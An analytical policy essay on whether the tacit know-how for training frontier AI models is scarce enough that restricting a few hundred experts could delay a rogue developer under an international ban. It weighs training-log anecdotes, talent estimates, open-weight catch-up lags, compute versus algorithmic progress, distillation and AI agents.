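The OPT-175B team also had trouble choosing its settings. A talk at the @Scale conference in 2022 listed the limits of small experiments among its main lessons. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* describe how the team gave up on one full-scale attempt, run 11, and took a different direction with run 12. The team recorded the reason for each experiment as well as the result, to give later decisions some context. Such reasoning usually stays in people's heads, but in this case it is available in a public document.

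When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it used about 16,000 chips and had 419 failures in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. Automation handled about 99 percent of them, whereas perhaps a third of the restarts for OPT-175B had needed a person. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but the change is too large for that alone to explain. About two years after OPT-175B, software could do most of what had kept nine people busy day and night.

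### A bug that went unnoticed for a trillion tokens

Automation works best on failures that stop the run and is much less useful when training continues but produces the wrong results. While OpenAI was training GPT-4.5, a rare bug in a summation routine caused silent errors, and Weights & Biases reports that engineers needed a lot of debugging to isolate it.

Hugging Face also had a silent fault while training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Nothing crashed and the model was learning, but after a trillion tokens it was performing worse than the team expected. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, the engineers noticed only because they were carefully comparing its progress with an earlier model's.

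They traced the problem to how they had split the model across several chips. Each chip held a slice of every layer and filled it with random numbers before training began. Computers generate such numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that the code had given every chip the same seed. The slices therefore started out alike when they should have differed, which presumably wasted some of the model's capacity.

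The engineers made a tiny correction, adding each chip's number to the seed so that no two chips had the same one. But this didn't repair the model, which had already learned from a bad start, so they had to restart the run.

Like the overlong wire in the TEA laser, this was a small mistake that was easy to correct but very hard to see. The hardest part was probably noticing that anything was wrong, because the loss falls during training even when the model could be doing better. The Hugging Face team had trained a model before and could compare the two runs. A newcomer would have no earlier run of its own, but could use another developer's published logs. Hugging Face has also described the bug, so other developers don't need to lose a trillion tokens of training to find it.

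The experience of Databricks, a data software company, gives a rough price for acquiring this know-how. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said in Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI* that the company had spent about $20 million on computers for DBRX, a model it released in 2024, and that only $4 million of this went on the run that produced the model. The other $16 million went on smaller trial runs, idle machines and mistakes of inexperience. The company clearly had a lot to learn, but $16 million is little money for a state, and even an experienced team would have needed some of those trial runs.

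### Who says that few people have the craft

The best-known figure comes from Naveen Rao, who was then in charge of generative AI at Databricks. The Wall Street Journal interviewed him in March 2024 about the difficulty of hiring, and Slashdot's *The AI Boom is Sending Silicon Valley's Talent Wars To New Extremes* (2024) reproduces the passage. Rao was guessing how many people he could hire, and estimated that there might be only a couple of hundred who had trained a language model from scratch *or* could help with hard problems such as hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The reporter paraphrased this estimate. In an essay for Blaze Media, the engineer Stephen Pimentel kept a "perhaps" but presented the paraphrase as a quotation and applied the figure only to the expertise needed to train cutting-edge models.

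Rao accepted a larger figure nine months later. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), he agreed when the interviewer asked whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model. He thought the number of people who build and run the computing infrastructure was growing, but that top researchers were scarce and finding one was "like looking for LeBron James", the basketball star.

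This distinction is a problem for the view that tacit knowledge is the bottleneck. Much of the craft in the training logs, such as splitting up the model and finding broken machines, is infrastructure work. Rao thought the scarce people were those who might have the next big idea, which is closer to algorithmic insight than to training know-how. He also said that Meta had basically caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic after starting years later, and that xAI had caught up extremely fast. He thought this happened because progress had more or less stopped. That explanation was wrong, but anyone who thinks tacit knowledge is the bottleneck still has to explain how the two companies caught up so quickly.

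Fortune (2026) also gives a figure of fewer than 1,000 researchers. Palazzolo suggested in The Information (*Why Research Talent Still Costs So Much*) that people who can develop models were perhaps scarcer than Nvidia's servers or training data.

The best support for these claims is what companies pay. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta offered signing bonuses as high as $100 million. Meta already had the chips and could read all the papers, so it must have thought the people would bring something else. But a company may pay that much to gain a few months on its rivals, or to get ideas that an employee could explain in an afternoon. High pay does not prove that a developer with more time would need these people.

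Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the bolder claim in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that within a few years the leading companies' secrets would matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He reasoned that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year, so a developer without two years of improvements needs about ten times as much computing power to keep up, and one without four years needs about a hundred times as much. He thought that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens at each company needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. The company could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely.

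Aschenbrenner mostly wanted to protect algorithmic insights, which can leak in a short conversation. He thought companies could still keep them secret, and gave the example of trading firms, which keep their edge even though someone could reveal it in an hour's conversation.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that, without much better security, China would obtain the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, or by about the middle of 2026. Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones, though theft may not be the main reason the gap is so short. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, Chinese companies brought home computer scientists who had trained in the United States, followed American advances closely and in some cases apparently distilled American models. The short gap is consistent with Aschenbrenner's fear that secrets would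 leak, but also with Chinese researchers having worked out most of the methods themselves.

*What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024) contains a better argument for know-how in the strict sense. In this podcast discussion, Schneider asked whether a state that stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's emails for a few months would have all it needed. Shawn Wang, a podcast host and engineer, thought the state would still lack the "hard-won expertise" of managing huge clusters of chips, and that some of this expertise might apply only to the data centre that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. His co-host Alessio Fanelli added that a developer needs experts in algorithms, systems and hardware, and that somebody with a brilliant idea may be unable to use it without the other experts. Because the knowledge is spread across several people, it is harder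 to steal, and a rogue developer could not get all of it by hiring one person.

The most recent of these statements is from Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), his testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, he listed "the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training" among the things that China may want to steal, along with model weights and chips. He did not say how hard this knowledge is to acquire. His example of unwritten skill came from a different technology, the machines that print the most advanced chips. He said a thief with the designs would still lack the decades of experience of the engineers who keep those machines running. But he also warned that companies are now putting such experience into digital form for AI agents to use, which makes it easier to steal.

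### From concentration to control

Even if only a few hundred people have the know-how for frontier training, that does not prove that restricting them would delay a rogue developer, a conclusion that depends on six premises.

1. Papers, code and open-weight models do not contain enough for a developer to train a frontier model, and it cannot quickly work out the rest. (See "The view that the know-how is soon rebuilt and computing power decides".)
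2. AI systems cannot supply the missing know-how. (See "The view that AI systems now supply the know-how".)
3. Only a few hundred people have it, and a developer cannot replace them with a team drawn from the much larger number who each know part of the craft. (See "How many people have the know-how, and whether teams or individuals hold it".)
4. Without these people, a developer with the same chips would take a good deal longer to reach its goal. (See "How much delay the loss of experts would cause".)
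5. Governments can identify these people and prevent them from working for a rogue developer or teaching its staff. (See "Whether people and what they know can be controlled".)
6. Few others learn the craft while the ban lasts. (See "Whether the know-how would fade under a long ban".)

A coalition needs the sixth premise if it hopes to hold a ban for decades, but not if it only wants to gain a few months, since few people could learn the whole craft in that time.

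None of the people who say the skills are concentrated makes this whole argument. Rao was describing a hiring problem. Aschenbrenner comes closest. He wanted key staff to accept constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave, but his aim was for the United States to build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues do want a ban that includes restrictions on research, but they rely heavily on controlling chips and think far more than a few hundred people have the relevant skills.

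Lohn recommended that the United States attract foreign researchers with visas and make them feel welcome enough to stay, which is almost the opposite of restriction. This would also keep experts away from a rival, but without forcing anyone to stay. Pimentel, in an essay for Blaze Media, gives a historical reason to prefer this approach. In the 1950s the United States suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies and deported him to China, where he became a leading figure in the country's weapons programmes.

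## The view that the know-how is soon rebuilt and computing power decides

Sceptics accept that frontier training takes know-how, but think a capable team can rebuild it within months once it knows that a result is possible and roughly what kind of method produced it. They think this explains how Meta and xAI caught up with companies that had started years earlier. In their view, a team cannot improvise the computing power for the final run and all the experiments before it. If they are right, a ban should concentrate on chips, and controls on a few hundred people would add little.

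This view can be right even if papers leave some things out. A new team will still run into bugs, loss spikes and misleading small experiments, but overcoming them takes computing time rather than years of apprenticeship. Databricks lost computing time to its inexperience but still ended up with a working model.

### How long others took to match GPT-3

The most detailed study of this kind of catching up is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities in late 2022. It looks at what happened after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. OpenAI published a paper about the model but did not release the weights. Cottier wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", which meant roughly that they predicted text, used all their parameters for every token, took at least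 10^23 operations to train and were about as capable as GPT-3 or more so. For each model he estimated the date, the computing cost and the core team's size, and asked what had helped or hindered its developers. Many of the figures are his best guesses.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, finished a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, but announced it much later. DeepMind already had the engineers, the data and the chips. In Cottier's view, though, DeepMind and Google had not appreciated how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with size, until they saw GPT-3. He guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have needed about six months to discover this itself, with a range of one to eighteen months.

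Meta was the first developer to deliberately copy GPT-3, succeed and publish the result. Its OPT-175B came out 23 months after GPT-3. Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. Cottier estimates that the computing for OPT-175B, including trial and error, cost about $6 million in total, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. Better chips account for much of the saving, but he also thinks replication had become technically easier because other developers had published methods and released software for large training runs.

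The 23-month delay makes copying look harder than it was. Elsewhere in the same series, Cottier estimates that Meta's project took about 78 days. Most of the delay therefore came before Meta started or after it finished, so the 78 days are the more relevant figure for a rogue developer in a hurry.

Cottier concluded that access to compute had held developers back the most, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the necessary expertise. He estimated that an average project of this kind spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (range 3 to 81). This ratio is a poor measure of how scarce the people were, because it leaves out the effort of finding and attracting them. He also thought that a project with more money could manage with less experienced staff, since it could afford more failed runs.

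A larger problem for the sceptics is that nobody in this record was much of an outsider. Cottier was 85 percent confident that in the two years after GPT-3 no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a comparable model by itself. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded, although it did train a much smaller model on donated chips. The organisations that succeeded had both money and experienced engineers, so their success can't show which mattered more.

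### Faster followers

Later cases seem to give the sceptics more support. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, describes how a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. They had little public information about how it worked. The team presumably knew a great deal about proteins already, so it lacked DeepMind's methods rather than a grounding in the subject.

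The other case is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the first reasoning model, meaning one trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Several companies followed within months, some using several times less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25. The essay compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had done it.

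OpenAI's secrecy before it released o1 seems to have held rivals back for longer than their lack of know-how did afterwards. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that the o1 project existed by November 2023, some ten months before the release. DeepSeek published R1 about four months after the release. But rumours about OpenAI's project had been going round since late 2023, and a rival that took them seriously could have started early, so the work may have taken longer than four months.

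*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a broader measure. For each major open-weight model, it looks back from the release date to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
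| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and by then it was 93 days behind. Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a wider gap in cybersecurity.

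These gaps have stayed short while frontier models improved enormously, but they understate how far behind the followers are. As Raschka says, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Many open-weight developers also train on the outputs of stronger models, so Shlegeris thinks they are further behind in their methods than in what their models can do. Meta, Amazon and Moonshot AI also all employ people who have trained large models before, so the lag shows how fast an experienced team with plenty of chips can follow a leader. A government considering personnel controls would want to know how fast a team without such people could do it, which the lag doesn't measure.

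### What developers have written down

A team without experienced people would have to rely on documents, and these have become much better. Hugging Face's playbook and the *K2-Horizon* logs cover bugs, failed restarts and other things that engineers used to learn about only on the job. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes training data and code along with the weights of its Olmo models. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium has done the same for a national model. Epoch AI reports that Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, though some of that gain may come from using stronger models' outputs. A public recipe is therefore not necessarily obsolete when a newcomer follows it.

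Developers leave out the data recipe more often than anything else. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. How much this matters is uncertain. Choosing the wrong mixture from the three it tested would have done the *K2-Horizon* team little harm, and a rogue developer could tolerate such a loss. But an experienced team had already judged those mixtures worth testing, and a novice's might be much worse.

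Public records also don't cover the largest training runs. The largest *K2-Horizon* run used about a fiftieth of 10^26 operations, a threshold that regulators have used to identify the most powerful models. Its logs don't include problems that appear only on much bigger clusters. A developer training at a larger scale than the public records cover would have to work through those problems itself, but one that only wanted to exceed the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a worked example to follow.

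Companies act as if what they keep unpublished is valuable. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are good evidence that Anthropic has valuable secrets, but not that it has valuable tacit knowledge, because the redacted information had already been written down.

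### What an insider knows

Shlegeris has tried to estimate the value of such secrets. He compared taking a job at a frontier company, with an employee's normal access to private information, to owning a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn *n* months later. He judged that the two would be equally useful for learning more if *n* were about 2.5. The company staff he had asked gave a similar figure on average.

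Other sceptics share his reasons. Competition makes companies release models soon after they finish them, open-weight models reveal a lot about how developers train, and information spreads through gossip. He could name only a few big technical secrets of recent years, such as the method behind o1, and all of them are now public. But he expected the insiders' advantage to grow if one company pulled far ahead and no longer felt pressure to release its best models.

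Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months supports the narrow claim that AI companies' secrets tend not to last long, but it does not measure how long a lack of experts would delay a rogue developer. He was valuing information by how much it would help him make AI go well. He gave little weight to technical details such as training settings and reinforcement-learning algorithms, because he thinks they hardly affect what researchers know about the risk of AI systems with the wrong goals. A rogue developer would want exactly those details. Shlegeris is also unusually well connected and hears things that a secret project in another country would not. Most importantly, he was valuing information, not skill. Someone could read every document in the company without ever having had to decide how far to roll back a failing training run.

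### Why copying does not close a gap in compute

The sceptics also claim that compute decides who can reach the frontier. The clearest argument for this is in an Epoch AI essay from April 2026. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI asks whether companies like these two could make up a tenfold disadvantage by using their chips more efficiently.

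A saving narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one. If a copied method makes training three times cheaper for everyone, both companies can do three times as much, and the gap between them is still tenfold. Copying mostly works this way, because the leaders read their rivals' papers too and researchers move in both directions. Copying is also slow. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a fresh training run, and the leaders would move on in the meantime. In practice, the company also has to find out what works, and both MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs. Training on the outputs of stronger models does favour the follower, but the essay's author guesses that this narrows the gap several times over without closing it. The author acknowledges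 that the evidence is limited.

This is persuasive as an account of a race, but under a ban the leaders would have stopped. A rogue developer would then be pursuing a fixed target, and a new three-month training run would delay it by only three months. It would still need enough compute to reach the target, but it would not matter that another developer had once had ten times as much.

The spending on experiments can also be read as evidence against the sceptics, because followers would have less to test if methods passed freely from one company to another. Companies use compute to run experiments that rebuild the knowledge they could not copy. An experienced engineer who knows which experiments to skip is therefore worth most to a developer that has few chips. Tighter limits on chips would increase what a rogue developer gains from hiring such people, so chip controls may make personnel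 controls more useful rather than redundant.

Compute alone cannot easily explain the leaders' success either. Companies with a lot of compute made most of the notable recent advances, but they also pay researchers the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusted for the cost of living.

### If methods matter more than compute

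The best objection to the sceptics comes from Anthropic, a company with plenty of compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also published figures that AI companies normally keep private. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. If better methods account for most of the progress, the people who know those methods ought to matter more than the sceptics allow.

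Some figures show how much a developer can improve a model after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

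The value of methods and compute can be compared directly. If methods improve threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth about two years of progress in methods. Ho and colleagues later estimated an improvement of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which makes the same advantage worth only about 15 months. On the later estimate, a developer with current methods and a tenth of the chips would do about as well as one with all the chips and methods from 15 months ago.

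Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, some of Anthropic's methods have not spread, even though its rivals know what its models can do. That would weaken the view that followers mostly need to know that a result is possible.

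But Kaplan was writing about methods, which need not be tacit. Many may be algorithmic insights, which a departing employee could easily pass on. His statement supports keeping secrets more clearly than it supports the view that training depends on years of practice.

It also weakens the case for relying on chips alone. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since small, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. The figure covered most of Anthropic's models, and the strongest ones had probably used more. He guessed that one of these took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods had since cut the compute needed to a third. A developer would then still need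 10^26 operations to match it, which is a hundred times the limit in the draft agreement.

### Whether finding new methods takes compute

Sceptics reply to Kaplan that methods themselves come out of experiments, and experiments need chips. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) found that this spending was growing about fourfold annually. Some of it goes on serving customers, but the rate of spending suggests that Anthropic does not think clever ideas can replace chips.

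Large experiments are hard to avoid because some methods work only at large scale. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a new network design makes training 1.1 times more efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times more efficient in a run of 10^25. A researcher who could do only the small run might well discard the design.

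Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the reply into an equation, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. With a tenth of the compute, a developer would progress at about 35 percent of its former speed, and with a tenth of the labour, at about 28 percent. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, but an equation of this form does not make compute decisive, because each input limits what the other can do. On these numbers, losing a given share of labour slows progress slightly more than losing the same share of compute.

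Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested the reply against the historical record. For each of 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. Many needed very little. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips, or 1/25,000 of the draft agreement's limit. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips at once for a short test.

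Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a strict cap on compute. About half could still have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This is weaker evidence against the sceptics' reply than it might seem. Barnett could count only what the papers reported, so he missed earlier failed experiments and most of the later work that established which ideas still held in large models. He also had no data on methods that closed companies never published, or on post-training, where the Sonnet models made their gains. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the median one will need about 10^24 operations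 by 2028. But a cap would probably rule out fewer ideas than his count implies, because researchers would find ways to use less compute.

Good ideas most likely often take little compute to find but a lot to confirm. If so, limits on chips would slow the confirming much more than the finding, and over a long ban, ideas found with little compute could gradually reduce the compute that a rogue developer needs. Anyone with the right training and one good machine could find such ideas, and most of the people able to do so are outside the few hundred who have run the largest training jobs. Restrictions designed for those experts would leave most of the others free to continue.

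## The view that AI systems now supply the know-how

The sceptics and their opponents both assume that a developer gets its know-how from people, either by hiring them or by letting its own staff learn. Others think this is out of date, because AI models have learned from much of what engineers have written about training and can now do some of the work. On this view, a rogue developer could use models in place of experienced engineers, and restricting experts would delay it only slightly.

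A model can substitute for an expert in two ways. A developer can use distillation to copy the abilities of a stronger model, skipping much of the work that produced them. The developer can also give the work of training to AI agents, which are models that write and run code, then use the results to choose what to try next.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker, already pretrained model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many questions and tasks and saves its answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. It then trains the student to predict those texts token by token. This is much easier than learning through reinforcement learning, because the teacher's worked solutions give the student an example to follow at every step. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard problem hundreds of times, and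 the only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded.

DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model, R1, which it used to train several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares their scores on three tests. AIME is a mathematics exam for strong American school pupils, MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

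| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of the teacher's ability, even though R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, of which it uses only a fraction for each token. The smallest student could solve most of the MATH problems but did little better than guessing on the science questions.

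Without distillation, a developer would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to match the students' scores on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. Epoch AI is wary of this large difference because it suggests that a single test can badly exaggerate the saving. The evidence from wider sets of tests is patchy. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. But OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities.

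Distillation also needs very little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas the largest *K2-Horizon* model trained on 15.1 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, training the 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens once would take about 8 × 10^20 operations. That is less than a thousandth of the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so limiting the size of training runs would not stop distillation.

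Distillation gives a developer the teacher's behaviour. It doesn't reveal how the teacher's developer chose the data or kept the training run stable, and anyone using it still has to pretrain a student model or download one. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation alone can produce broad reasoning ability. It cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who points out that this usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own trial and error. A developer would still have to build the tasks and software for that. Distillation also mainly helps a developer catch up. Once a ban had stopped the leading companies, no better teachers would appear, and a rogue developer that wanted to surpass the existing models would have to work out how to do so itself.

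### The accusations against Chinese companies

A developer can distil a rival's model without access to its weights by posing as an ordinary customer and collecting the model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

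Some of the details matter more than the totals because they concern skills, not just answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude score answers against lists of criteria for reinforcement learning and reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. It says companies also use such campaigns to generate tens of thousands of different reinforcement learning tasks. A developer that gets a strong model to set its tasks and score the results has less need for staff with those skills.

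Anthropic gives fairly specific reasons for naming these companies. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that data attached to the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

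It is less clear how much the Chinese models gained from Claude. Anthropic says that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models, but a count of exchanges only measures how hard they tried. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as were used to distil R1. Lambert thinks that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

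None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations, but later accusations drew replies. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic made a similar complaint in June about operators linked to Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

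In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build its model Kimi K3. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside experts complained of a lack of evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Anthropic's Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

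If Xian's dates are right, Moonshot couldn't have used Fable 5 in K3's pretraining, which takes weeks or months. But two weeks might be enough to collect a few billion tokens and train a nearly finished model on them, so Moonshot could still have used Fable 5 late in K3's training.

Even if every accusation is true, these cases are weak evidence of what distillation could do for a developer without experts. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba all employ people who have pretrained large models. Distillation may have saved those people time and compute, but they still decided what to ask the models for and how to use the outputs.

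### Agents that do the work of training

A developer that used agents would be replacing the engineers themselves. An agent can adapt a public training program to a new cluster, run a series of ablations overnight and tabulate the results. When a run fails, the agent can search the logs of thousands of chips for the first error and restart from a checkpoint. In principle, it could also compare repeated failures with the published logs of other runs to decide how far to roll back, a decision the *K2-Horizon* team left to an engineer.

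If models can do this work, distillation also transfers some of the know-how for training. A student model that has learned from its teacher to write and debug training code can help its owner train the next model.

Cryptography offers a good example of AI agents taking on specialist engineering. RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors, and researchers test their factoring methods on a public list of challenge numbers. The record for the largest number factored had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), it was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source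 software to graphics processors (the type of chip on which most developers train AI) and ran it on idle machines.

That is much like what the developers of Solar Open had to do to train on new chips. The RSA work was easier in one respect, because anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the two primes together, so an agent soon finds out if it has gone wrong. A training run has no such check, which is why the bug in SmolLM3 went unnoticed for so long. Agents are likely to take over the parts of the craft with quick, clear feedback first, such as making code run faster or finding broken machines. Choosing a data mixture for a three-month run is harder to learn by trial and error. Lu and Weis both worked at AI companies and used agents as tools, so the records don't show what agents would do unsupervised.

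At the leading companies, AI now writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. The companies still need experts to decide which experiments are worth running and whether to believe the results, and an engineer who directs fifty agents may be more valuable than one who writes code by hand. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the benefit to companies of using AI in their own research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but it expected this to change within a few years, and models have improved a good deal since then.

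How much this matters depends on whether agents replace experts or only assist them. The equation Tadepalli uses for progress in methods combines the work of people and AI systems into a single quantity of labour. By this equation, if agents do nine-tenths of the labour, a developer that lost all its experts but kept its agents and compute would progress at about 94 percent of its former speed (0.9^0.55). But the equation treats an hour of an agent's work as interchangeable with some amount of an expert's, which is what the two sides dispute. If the experts' tenth consists of decisions that agents make badly and that the rest of the work depends on, losing the experts could nearly halt the project.

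A direct test would be to give chips, the public documents and good AI agents to a capable team that had never trained a large model, then compare its results with those of a similar team that also had two or three veterans. The difference would be a fair measure of what the veterans still add. Measures of how much code AI writes, or how much faster experienced staff work with it, can't show this because the experts are present throughout.

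### Whether a model can learn what experts cannot say

Harry Collins, who studied the TEA laser, doubts that models can replace experts. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new knowledge begins in conversation within small groups of specialists, and that some of it reaches print only later. Language models learn from text, so they get established knowledge but miss what specialists are still working out.

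Collins and Thorne give the example of a paper criticising the standard way of detecting gravitational waves, which Collins sent to a group of physicists who study them. One of the physicists called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it. Their reasons included the paper's style and the fact that they had never heard of the journal. Collins and Thorne think people learn to make such judgements by spending years among specialists, in discussions that no model has access to.

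Collins and Thorne also ran an experiment with a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the standard problem, a game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another one to reveal a goat, and the contestant can double the chance of winning the car by switching. In the experiment's version, the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse. Collins and Thorne gave this version to 20 language models in April 2025, and all 20 recommended switching. Fourteen people also replied, and Collins and Thorne kept ten of their answers. All ten raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat.

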